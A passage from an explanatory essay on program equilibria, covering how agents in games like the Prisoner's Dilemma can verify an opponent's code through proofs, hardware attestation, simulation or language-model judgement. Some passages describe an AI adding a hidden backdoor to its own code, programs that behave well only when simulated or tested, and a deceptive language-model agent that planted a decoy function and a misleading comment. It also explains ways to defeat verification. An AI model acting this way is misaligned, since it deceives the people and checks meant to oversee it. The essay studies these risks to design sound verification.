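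Testing an opponent's program does not show how it will act in a real match, because its owner can make it act differently outside the tests. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish a real match from a test.

An effective guarantee also has to cover the program's input. Otherwise a company could run its genuine FairBot on DefectBot's code instead of the competitor's, and truthfully report that FairBot defected. The action that counts must also be the one the program returned. The loading dock could ensure this by accepting a list only with evidence that the published scheduler produced it from the day's orders and the competitor's code. Without that evidence, the dock would treat all the company's trucks as ordinary. This works because every list has to pass through the dock, but it would not stop a company from gaining an advantage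 in a way that bypasses the list.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can report which program they are running, which is called remote attestation. When a program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of its code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key the manufacturer can vouch for. The signed report can also include the program's input and output, and a random number the recipient has just chosen, so that nobody can present an old report as new. The recipient checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read.

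Stiennon suggests combining several measures to show that the displayed program is the one that acts. One is secure enclaves, which are parts of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. Another is secure boot, which checks each piece of software as the machine starts. He also suggests auditing the factories that make the chips, because a dishonest manufacturer could defeat the other measures.

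Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe this kind of hardware as fast, but note that users must trust the vendor and the enclave's implementation. The recipient believes the signed report because of who made the chip. But the player with a reason to cheat may have physical access to the chip. If they extracted its secret key, they could sign false reports until the manufacturer revoked the key.

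Attestation can also keep code private. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a related way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. In a program game, two companies could check the fingerprint of a published referee program running in an enclave, then send it their schedulers. The referee would give each scheduler the other's code but release only the two lists, so neither company would see its competitor's code.

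### Proving that a model produced an output

A cryptographic proof can show what a program did without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. For a neural network, the owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner then attaches to each output a proof that the network with those weights produced it from a given input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

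Checking such a proof can take much less work than running the network again. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a sum of products. Xia and colleagues explain that many systems check these sums with the sumcheck protocol, which works as follows.

1. The prover claims that 2ⁿ terms add up to v.
2. The prover divides the terms into two halves and sends a simple polynomial g. Its values g(0) and g(1) should be the sums of the two halves, so the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v.
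3. The verifier picks a random number r. The prover must now justify the value g(r), which is a sum of half as many terms that mixes the two halves.
4. After n rounds only one term is left, and the verifier checks it against the commitment.

If v is wrong, g must be wrong too. A wrong polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few values of r, so the prover will almost certainly have to justify another false sum in the next round. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. For steps that are not sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

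This kind of proof, unlike one in Peano Arithmetic, has a small chance of establishing something false. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates that chance as 2⁻¹⁰³ for his system, or about 1 in 10³¹, assuming that its hash function behaves like a random one. A bug in the checking software is a greater risk to FairBot's owner.

The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical, citing one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A model makes a pass for each token it writes, so proving a reply of 2,000 tokens one pass at a time would take over 18 days.

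Newer systems can prove a whole reply at once. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove what a model with 32 billion weights did with 4,096 tokens of text, including the prompt and the reply. This proof took about 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents at public prices. It is 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a much larger model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a separate system for companies that do not publish their weights.

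| System | Weights in the model | Reported proving speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | 124 million | up to 174 tokens per minute | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second, according to the vendor | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
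| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 111 tokens per second | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one test case | Song |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different machines and prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply by default. FlashProve also does not check the random choices that many models make when they pick the next token. In a match between agents, the owner of a model that cooperated nine times out of ten could run it until it defected, then prove that the model had produced that answer. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the other party supplies.

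Exact proofs also require a change to the model. Rounding can make a network's results differ slightly between machines, and one different token can change the rest of a reply. Sable therefore produces proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, this version's preferred next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. The two versions could act differently in the same match, so an opponent has to reason about the whole-number version.

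### Keeping the weights secret

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that around 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. FlashProve-Next is meant to hide the weights and any secret instructions, but according to Song, part of the argument that its fastest version reveals nothing is still open. The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described proofs of language models' outputs as early-stage infrastructure that could not yet replace ordinary high-speed service. Sable's factor of 50 still fits that description.

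If a small verified program makes an agent's final decision, the agent's owner needs to prove only what that program did. This can avoid most of this work and keep the agent's network secret.

If an agent's decision code is itself secret, FairBot has nothing to read. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that each agent could prove a property of its own decision procedure, then convert the long formal proof into a compact zero-knowledge one. The opponent would learn only that the property holds. The essay presents this as a rough idea. The theorems about FairBot do not cover it as they stand, because they concern agents that act on proofs in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, while these agents would act on cryptographic evidence that a proof exists.

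The essay also warns that an AI system could add a backdoor to its own code that no feasible inspection would find. Neither attestation nor a proof of one output would expose it, because the code containing the backdoor is the code that runs. A formal proof that the agent cooperates on every permitted input would rule out a backdoor that makes it defect.

### Cheaper checks

Some methods give up certainty for speed. *TOPLOC* records a summary of a network's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But as Solberg notes, the checker needs a copy of the model, so the owner cannot keep the weights secret from the checker.

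In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the owner commits to all of the network's internal values and reveals only a few for checking. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's output. The faster method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different internal values.

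A check that sometimes misses a substitution can work well for a service that handles thousands of requests, because a dishonest provider will eventually get caught. In a one-shot game, the checker has only one chance. Suppose the check catches a substituted program with probability p, and a player who is caught pays a fine of F. Against a cooperator, a player who substitutes a defector has an expected payoff of 3 − pF, compared with 2 for playing honestly. The fine deters substitution only if F is more than 1/p. If the check catches one substitution in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 units, over three times the highest payoff in the game.

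### Letting someone else run the programs

A simpler solution is to give the players' programs to a third party. The loading dock could run both schedulers itself, give each the other's code, and use the lists they return. Neither company could substitute another program, because the dock would run the copies it had received. This is the program game as Tennenholtz defined it, and it requires little beyond running the two programs. However, the companies have to trust the dock to run them honestly.

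A smart contract can replace a trusted referee. Many computers on a blockchain run the same public program and compare results, so no single operator can change the outcome. Because every computer has to repeat the work, this is practical only for small programs. A FairBot that receives a short proof might be small enough, but a large language model would not be. The contract could instead check a proof of the model's output, though a 135-megabyte proof would probably be too large.

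Another option is to have several providers run the program and call in a referee only if they disagree. To find the first step on which they disagree, the providers compare their intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever part contains the first difference, and so on. This takes about 40 comparisons for a program with a trillion steps. The referee then runs only the disputed step to learn who was wrong.

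Xia and colleagues note that this method needs only one honest provider. But honest providers must get exactly the same results on different machines, which is another reason to use whole numbers. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes an incentive problem called the Verifier's Dilemma. If cheating is rare, a provider can save money by approving results without checking them, and if every provider does this, cheating becomes safe again.

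| Method | What the players must trust | Who can see a player's code |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | the chip's manufacturer and the enclave | nobody else, if a referee program in the enclave runs the match |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | the cryptography and the checking software | nobody else, but FairBot cannot read it either |
| Trusted referee | the referee | the referee |
| Smart contract | the contract's code and most of the computers that run it | everyone |
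| Several providers with a referee for disputes | at least one provider, and the referee | every provider |

### How much an agent has to know

So far, each agent has known its opponent's program exactly. Real agents will often know less, perhaps only which company built the opponent or how it answered some questions. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much knowledge cooperation requires, using a library of eight programs that includes FairBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot.

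Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. A program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution level. Suppose FairBot's belief assigns 50% to FairBot, 35% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with the first two, which total 85%, so it cooperates at a caution level of 80% but defects at 90%.

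This FairBot is no longer guaranteed to avoid exploitation. If the opponent is DefectBot, FairBot's owner gets 0. The proofs that FairBot found about the other candidates are still valid, but they are about programs it isn't facing.

The researchers used two kinds of signal to form the beliefs. Behavioral signals make two programs hard to distinguish if they act alike against most opponents, and syntactic signals do so if their source code has a similar structure. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, so it is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the program. The researchers varied transparency in steps of 0.01, calculating the equilibria and repeating their population simulations at each step.

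With behavioral signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. If uncertainty is measured in bits, as is usual, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much doubt as a choice among three equally likely programs.

| Caution level | Transparency needed, behavioral signals | Transparency needed, syntactic signals |
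|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation needs a signal that raises the opponent's total to the caution level when a player submits a cooperative program, but leaves it below that level when the player switches to a defector, so that the opponent defects in return. A higher caution level is harder to reach, and a program that requires certainty has to identify exactly which program it faces. The transparency needed rose at every step from 0.5 to 1.

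Even with full transparency, the cooperative equilibria depend on FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues found that in every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. A population of only CooperateBots also cooperates, but DefectBot can invade it.

The researchers calculated these thresholds for one set of programs and did not observe real agents. They also used slightly different payoffs, 0 each for mutual defection and −1 for an exploited cooperator. Equilibria in which each player picks a single program would be the same with the payoffs used here, because the order of the payoffs is the same, but the population results could differ. The thresholds also assume that the proofs in FairBot's undecided matches with DBot and EBot do not fit within the budget. When the researchers assumed that these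 proofs do fit, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but no single threshold guaranteed it. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency helps in general, since giving programs more information can change how they act.

The small library may make cooperation look easier than it really is. Players in the experiments could choose only from the eight programs, but a real player could write a ninth to fool the signal. A copy of FairBot with one line changed to make it defect would produce almost the same syntactic signal. A program that acted like FairBot in every test and defected only in the real match would fool a behavioral signal. Agents facing such opponents would probably need to know much more about them than a transparency of 0.07 or 0.14 provides.

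## Using simulation or judgement in place of proof

An agent can check whether its opponent will cooperate by running the opponent's program, or by having a language model read the code and predict what it will do. Both methods take far less work than a formal proof, and both have led to cooperation, but they protect the agent's owner less well.

### Simulation that stops

If two programs each run the other to copy its action, every run has to wait for another, so neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a program that sometimes cooperates without running the other.

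```
ε-grounded FairBot, given the opponent's code:
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent's program on ε-grounded FairBot's code
               and take the action it returns
```

When two copies meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so a chain has 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that action, and so on back to the program that is actually playing. Both owners therefore get a payoff of 2 every time, however small ε is. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

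To see whether a player could do better against this program by defecting, let c be the probability that the player's program cooperates with it. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In the payoff table used here, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the player's average payoff is

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)c) − c = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

A program that always defects has c = 0 and earns 1 + 2ε, while one that always cooperates earns 2. If ε is below 1/2, the payoff rises with c, so full cooperation is best and two copies are in equilibrium.

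The formula also covers programs that defect only occasionally. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how harshly to treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time. ε-grounded FairBot responds in proportion, so if ε is 0.1, it cooperates with such an opponent 95.5% of the time. The opponent then averages 1.96 instead of the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

A smaller ε leaves less for a defector to gain but makes the chain longer.

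| ε | Average payoff of a constant defector | Average number of runs | Number of runs that 99% of chains stay within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

For short programs, even thousands of runs take little time. If the opponent is a neural network that takes a minute to decide, the total time grows quickly because each run has to wait for the one inside it. With ε at 0.1, a decision would take ten minutes on average, and one in a hundred would take more than 44 minutes. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the program's weaknesses.

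ε-grounded FairBot's owner also has a weaker guarantee than FairBot's. Against a constant defector, the owner averages 1 − ε, and no opponent can push the average lower. But in any single match the owner may get 0, either because the program cooperated without looking or because the opponent acts at random and cooperated only in the simulation.

ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate with a wide range of programs. It responds only to the opponent's action, so the opponent's comments, programming language and tangled code don't matter. Two versions with different values of ε also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld later showed that ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot do too. If there were a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot would find it and cooperate. Every simulation of FairBot would then return "cooperate", so ε-grounded FairBot would always cooperate too. By Löb's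 theorem, such a proof exists. However, simulating FairBot means running its proof search, so this match is feasible in practice only if someone supplies the proof.

### What simulation can and cannot achieve

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) regard simulation as more practical than proof, partly because it works on programs that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks. But ε-grounded FairBot does not extend easily to three players, because if each program simulates both of its opponents, every run can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability that the simulations ever end is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

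A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program that detects a defection can punish everyone by defecting itself. It fails in games where punishment has to target the player who defected first, because a single simulation can't show whether a player who defects is doing so first or punishing someone else.

Cooper and colleagues' own program first draws a random number of steps. It then simulates all the other programs, controlling their random numbers so that each one is on an earlier step. Programs on the first step act without simulating anyone, so the process ends. A simulated program cannot determine how many steps come after its own, so it cannot behave well only in simulations. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and repeating them all would make the average running time infinite when ε is small. Storing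 each result for reuse makes the average finite.

If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can sustain any outcome in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are impossible. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. The first pirate can get 14 by defecting, even if the others defect in response. The others can prevent this only if both hire lawyers, which forces a split of 9 pieces each. But their programs run separate simulations, so one may detect a defection that the other misses, and a single lawyer achieves nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying only on simulation cannot make full cooperation an equilibrium in this game.

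The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem, and in some games only one side needs to simulate. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money when the simulation returns $4, player 2 could keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return $4, player 2 can't gain by sometimes keeping everything.

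### Reading code without proving anything

A program can also look for clues in its opponent's code, without running it or proving anything about it. Tournament results suggest that this is hard to do well. In 2013, members of LessWrong entered programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyze the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. In the early tournament that Oesterheld recalled, a defector with cooperative words in its code came first. The organizers of a 2014 tournament instead gave programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents safely.

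Filan took part in a later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, and the organizers disqualified any program that ran too long. Many programs cooperated if the opponent's code contained a particular string of text. Filan thought such tricks were better than nothing for entrants who could not write a cleverer program within the limits. He realized afterwards that, because each person could enter three programs and bet on the winner, the best plan under the rules was to pick a likely winner, enter programs that cooperated only with it, and bet on it.

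Similarity-based cooperation, which Oesterheld and several colleagues proposed in 2023, relaxes CliqueBot's test. An agent cooperates if its opponent is similar enough to itself, without needing an exact match or full access to the code. If a player switches to a defector, the two agents become less similar, so the other agent defects too. This works only if the measure of similarity detects the switch, even when just one line of code has changed.

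### Language models that read and write programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. The models had to say whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public code library, would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was mainly following the logic. The models were less accurate on strategies that act at random. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

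Predicting an opponent's move with 88% accuracy could be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose a one-shot game gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and gives a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator 0. One agent cooperates if a model predicts that its opponent will, and otherwise defects. If the model misjudges a share e of both cooperators and defectors, a cooperator averages 2 − 2e against this agent and a defector averages 1 + 2e, so cooperating is better when e is below 1/4. With 12% errors, the averages are 1.76 and 1.24.

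But this assumes that errors are random, and a dishonest player can look for a program that the model misreads. A defector that the model always mistakes for a cooperator earns 3 every time. The strategies in the library were not written to fool a language model, so the 88% does not show how well a model would do against strategies that were.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten-round games against each other. Each pair played ten games, and after each one the agents could study the opponent's program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, others to maximize it cooperatively and without deception, and others to mislead the opponent where that helped. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins at the other's expense.

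The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderate amounts to them. The researchers then modeled a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the agents told simply to maximize their payoff always took over.

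One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to hide that its program predicted the opponent's next move. It asked for a decoy function and a comment describing the method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". These wouldn't affect a proof search, since they don't change what the program does, but they could mislead a model that relies on names and comments.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game. After that they relied more on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, using rules like tit for tat. Relying on history makes sense when the same players meet repeatedly, but it limits what the experiment can show about one-shot games.

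The same problem affects the study's test of similarity. The researchers asked pairs of agents based on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without consulting each other. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit for tat as a fallback. Two programs that followed only this advice would cooperate in every round without comparing any code. The instructions also suggested counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, the kind of test that Oesterheld's tournament winner defeated.

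### Strategies written in prose

Glass argues that if a language model has to interpret the opponent's program anyway, players might as well submit their strategies in ordinary language. In his game, one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each player has a turn as dictator against every strategy, including a copy of their own. Over the two turns, a player always gets more by taking than by sharing, but both do better if both share, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

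Glass ran a tournament of nine strategies with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The strategies shared in 55 of the 81 cases.

| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other player would share with me | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperative players, except those who also share with defectors | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
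| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The four strategies not listed all share under some condition and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Because Glass assumed that extra units matter less to a player who already has many, the recipient in this tournament gained about five times as much from a share as the dictator lost. In the payoff table used here, the ratio is only 2. When Glass varied the ratio and modeled a population in which successful strategies spread, Selfish almost disappeared at a ratio of 2 as well.

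Two copies of Mirror raise the same problem as two FairBots. Each shares only if the other would, so the rule allows both to share or both to take. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, and ε-grounded FairBot avoids the problem by sometimes cooperating without looking at its opponent. Nothing in Mirror's rule decides between the two outcomes, so the judge had to choose. It chose sharing because it interpreted the strategy as cooperative in spirit, but a less charitable judge could follow the same text and have both copies take everything.

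Glass checked the results with two other judges. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 of 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78, and every disagreement was over a borderline judgement about a conditional strategy. A safety filter wrongly stopped Claude Fable 5 from deciding eight cases, so another model decided them. This agreement is encouraging, but the nine strategies are short and state their rules openly. Glass points out that strategies that misrepresent themselves would change how the game works.

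Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are both meant to share with cooperators and punish defectors, yet they took from each other. Cooperation coalition punishes players who share with everyone, and Chivalry punishes anyone who punishes those players. A more accurate judge would not help, because both strategies were working as intended.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Changing the game can remove the need to inspect the opponent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents with four such changes. The payoffs used here show how each can work.

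- **Repetition.** Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that a player who defects meets defection from then on. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation pays if p is at least 1/2. ε-grounded FairBot's limit has the same source, because its chain of simulations acts like a repeated game that continues with probability 1 − ε.
- **Reputation.** Later partners learn how a player has behaved and can refuse to cooperate with a defector. This requires reliable records and enough future partners to outweigh the gain from defecting.
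- **Mediators.** A third party offers to act for the players. If both accept, it cooperates for both. If only one accepts, it defects for that one. Accepting is never worse than refusing, and when both accept they get 2 each. A loading dock could offer this by labeling both companies' trucks itself.
- **Contracts.** The players agree that a defector will pay the other player a penalty. Any penalty above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does, as long as someone can detect the defection and collect the money.

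Glass cites a finding by Tewolde and colleagues that models with stronger reasoning defect more readily when they play only once. He suggests that the same models would cooperate conditionally if they could read each other's strategies. His tournament does not test this, because the models in it had no payoffs of their own and judged strategies that others had written.

Mediators and contracts suit opaque agents well, because a third party can act for an agent or collect a penalty from it without anyone having to understand its code. But the third party needs the power to do this, and some agents may not have one that both sides accept.

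### Comparing proof, simulation and judgement

| | Proof (FairBot) | Simulation (ε-grounded FairBot) | Judgement by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a decision | checking a proof, if someone supplies it; a blind search is hopeless | about 1/ε runs when two copies meet | one reading of the opponent's code or strategy |
| Protection against exploitation | the owner never gets 0 if the proof system is sound | the owner averages at least 1 − ε but can get 0 in a single match | none guaranteed; it depends on the model's errors |
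| Which opponents can gain its cooperation | those with a short enough proof that they cooperate | any that cooperate when run, including neural networks | any that the model judges cooperative |
| Access needed | the opponent's code | a copy of the opponent to run, though not necessarily to read | code, or a description that is true |

All three methods fail if the agent that acts is not the one that was examined. Simulation can fail even when it is the same agent, because an opponent that can tell a simulation from the real match, for instance by checking the clock, can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

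Simulation also requires the opponent's inputs. If a competitor's scheduling program reads only public orders, running it on today's orders shows what it will do today, and a proof would add little. But the program may read confidential orders that the company running the simulation never sees. Simulating it on invented orders doesn't establish what it will do with the real ones. A proof that it labels trucks honestly for every possible set of orders covers the confidential ones without revealing them.

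The same proof rules out hidden triggers, such as a particular order number that makes the scheduler exaggerate. A simulation that didn't include that number would miss the trigger, and a language model would probably miss it too if it were hidden in a neural network's weights.

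## Deciding whether the proof repays its cost

A proof can rule out a hidden trigger that a simulation would miss, but it takes computation. The usual argument that two FairBots are in equilibrium assumes that this computation doesn't reduce their payoffs, and it fails if checking reduces them at all.

Suppose checking a proof reduces a player's payoff by c per match, so that two FairBots earn 2 − c each. A player who switches to CooperateBot, which checks nothing, still gets the other FairBot's cooperation and earns the full 2. The other player then does best by submitting DefectBot, which earns 3. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot but has the same weakness. A program that defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program passes both of PrudentBot's tests with almost no computation.

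When checking is free, players have no reason to skip it. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, FairBot usually ended up sharing the population with CooperateBot and one other cooperative program, since all three earned 2. Suppose instead that checking subtracts c from a player's payoff. By a simple calculation, which is not theirs, checking saves a player 1 whenever the opponent is a DefectBot, so it is worthwhile only if DefectBots make up at least a share c of the population. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot all earn the same when half the population are FairBots, a share c are DefectBots and the rest are CooperateBots. If c is 0.01, 1% of the population are DefectBots and everyone averages 1.98. A population may never reach this balance, because one made up entirely of DefectBots is also stable.

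### Charging for computation

In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) discounts each player's payoff according to how long their program runs. If the program takes t steps, the payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current technology. If the program never stops, its owner's payoff is 0.

The table applies this charge to two FairBots that receive a proof and only have to check it, assuming 1,000 steps per symbol.

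| Length of proof | Steps | Payoff from mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million symbols | 10⁹ | 1.998 |
| 100 million symbols | 10¹¹ | 1.81 |
| 1 billion symbols | 10¹² | 0.74 |

Two players who defect immediately get 1 each, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at about 690 million symbols. If FairBot searched blindly against DefectBot, its owner's payoff of 1 would shrink to almost nothing. Fortnow similarly points out that a chess player does better to resign immediately if perfect play takes long enough to compute.

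Cooperation can still be an equilibrium in this model. Fortnow's programs compare texts, as CliqueBot does, and punish any program that doesn't match. This also deters players from skipping the comparison, because a program without it has a different text. But each player must gain more from the agreement than they lose by spending time on it. In one of Fortnow's examples, an agreement gives a player exactly what they could get by acting immediately, so even a tiny penalty for time makes them abandon it.

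*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) applies the same kind of discount to other games. Its proofs can ignore very long computations because discounting reduces their payoff to almost nothing. Likewise, a FairBot's owner has no reason to run a search beyond some length, even if a longer search would find a proof.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) use a more general model, in which a player's payoff can depend on a program's running time, memory, size or use of randomness. In their first example, a player earns $2 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. For a large enough number, computing the answer costs more than the extra dollar it earns.

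In their model, a penalty for computation can even help cooperation. They consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds and payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 5 for a lone defector. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. But this requires extra memory to count the rounds, and if later rounds count for less, a small penalty for that memory outweighs the gain. With 50 rounds, each worth 90% of the one before, a penalty of just over 0.01 is enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium.

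In the one-shot game, a penalty for complexity works against cooperation, because no program is simpler than DefectBot. Such penalties can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that rock-paper-scissors has none when choosing at random carries a larger penalty than always making the same choice.

Their model assumes that players already know what resources every program needs to run, and it leaves out the effort of working out which program is best. For a verified agent, most of the effort may come before it runs, when engineers write the specification and the proof.

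### Paying to check the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If the system is honest, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it is dishonest, Bobble takes $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. Alice can refuse the deal, trust Bobble blindly, or pay $7,000 to simulate the system first.

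If Alice always checked, Bobble would always be honest, and Alice could save money by not checking. In the equilibrium with cooperation, Bobble therefore cheats 7% of the time, so that checking saves Alice $7,000 on average, exactly what it costs. Alice checks five times in six, which leaves Bobble a one-in-six chance of getting away with $150,000. That chance is worth $25,000, the same as being honest. The other rows of the table repeat this calculation for other costs.

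| Cost of checking | How often Bobble cheats | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| above $20,000 | Alice refuses the deal | $0 | $0 |

A higher cost makes Bobble cheat more often, without making Alice check less often, until the deal is no longer worth making. Refusing the deal is also an equilibrium at every cost in the table, because Alice has no reason to check a company she expects to cheat.

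These results do not apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has checked chooses the action with the highest payoff. Defecting always has the higher payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so such a player would gain nothing by checking. FairBot can benefit from checking because its code commits it to cooperate if the check shows that the other player will.

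Checking is less useful if it reveals only the probability that an agent will cooperate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice gains $20,000 if the agent cooperates and loses $100,000 if it doesn't, and a check costs $2,000. The agent would have to cooperate at least 85% of the time for Alice to recover the cost of checking. But once she has paid, she will accept any probability above about 83%, so the agent's owner has no reason to offer a higher one. Alice foresees this and never pays, so cooperation fails however cheap the check is.

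It can return if Alice can also trust the agent with a smaller amount. The agent must then cooperate about 88% of the time to earn her full trust, which is enough to make a cheap check worthwhile. FairBot avoids the problem by cooperating only when it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate.

### A break-even rule

The following rule is a simple illustration and does not come from the literature. Let F be the fixed cost of verifying an agent and c the cost of checking the other side at each meeting. Let g be the gain from cooperating, compared with what the agent's owner would otherwise get, and q the probability that the other side is also verified. Verification pays for itself after N meetings if

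N(qg − c) > F.

At Klein and colleagues' figure of $362 per line, seL4's 8,700 lines cost about $3.15 million. Suppose an agent costs this much to verify, cooperation gains its owner $20 per meeting, and each check costs $1. The table shows how many meetings are needed to break even at this verification cost and at one-hundredth of it.

| Share of others verified (q) | Net gain per meeting | Meetings if F is $3.15 million | Meetings if F is $31,500 |
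|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | never breaks even | never breaks even |
| 10% | $1 | 3,150,000 | 31,500 |
| 50% | $9 | 350,000 | 3,500 |
| 100% | $19 | about 166,000 | about 1,660 |

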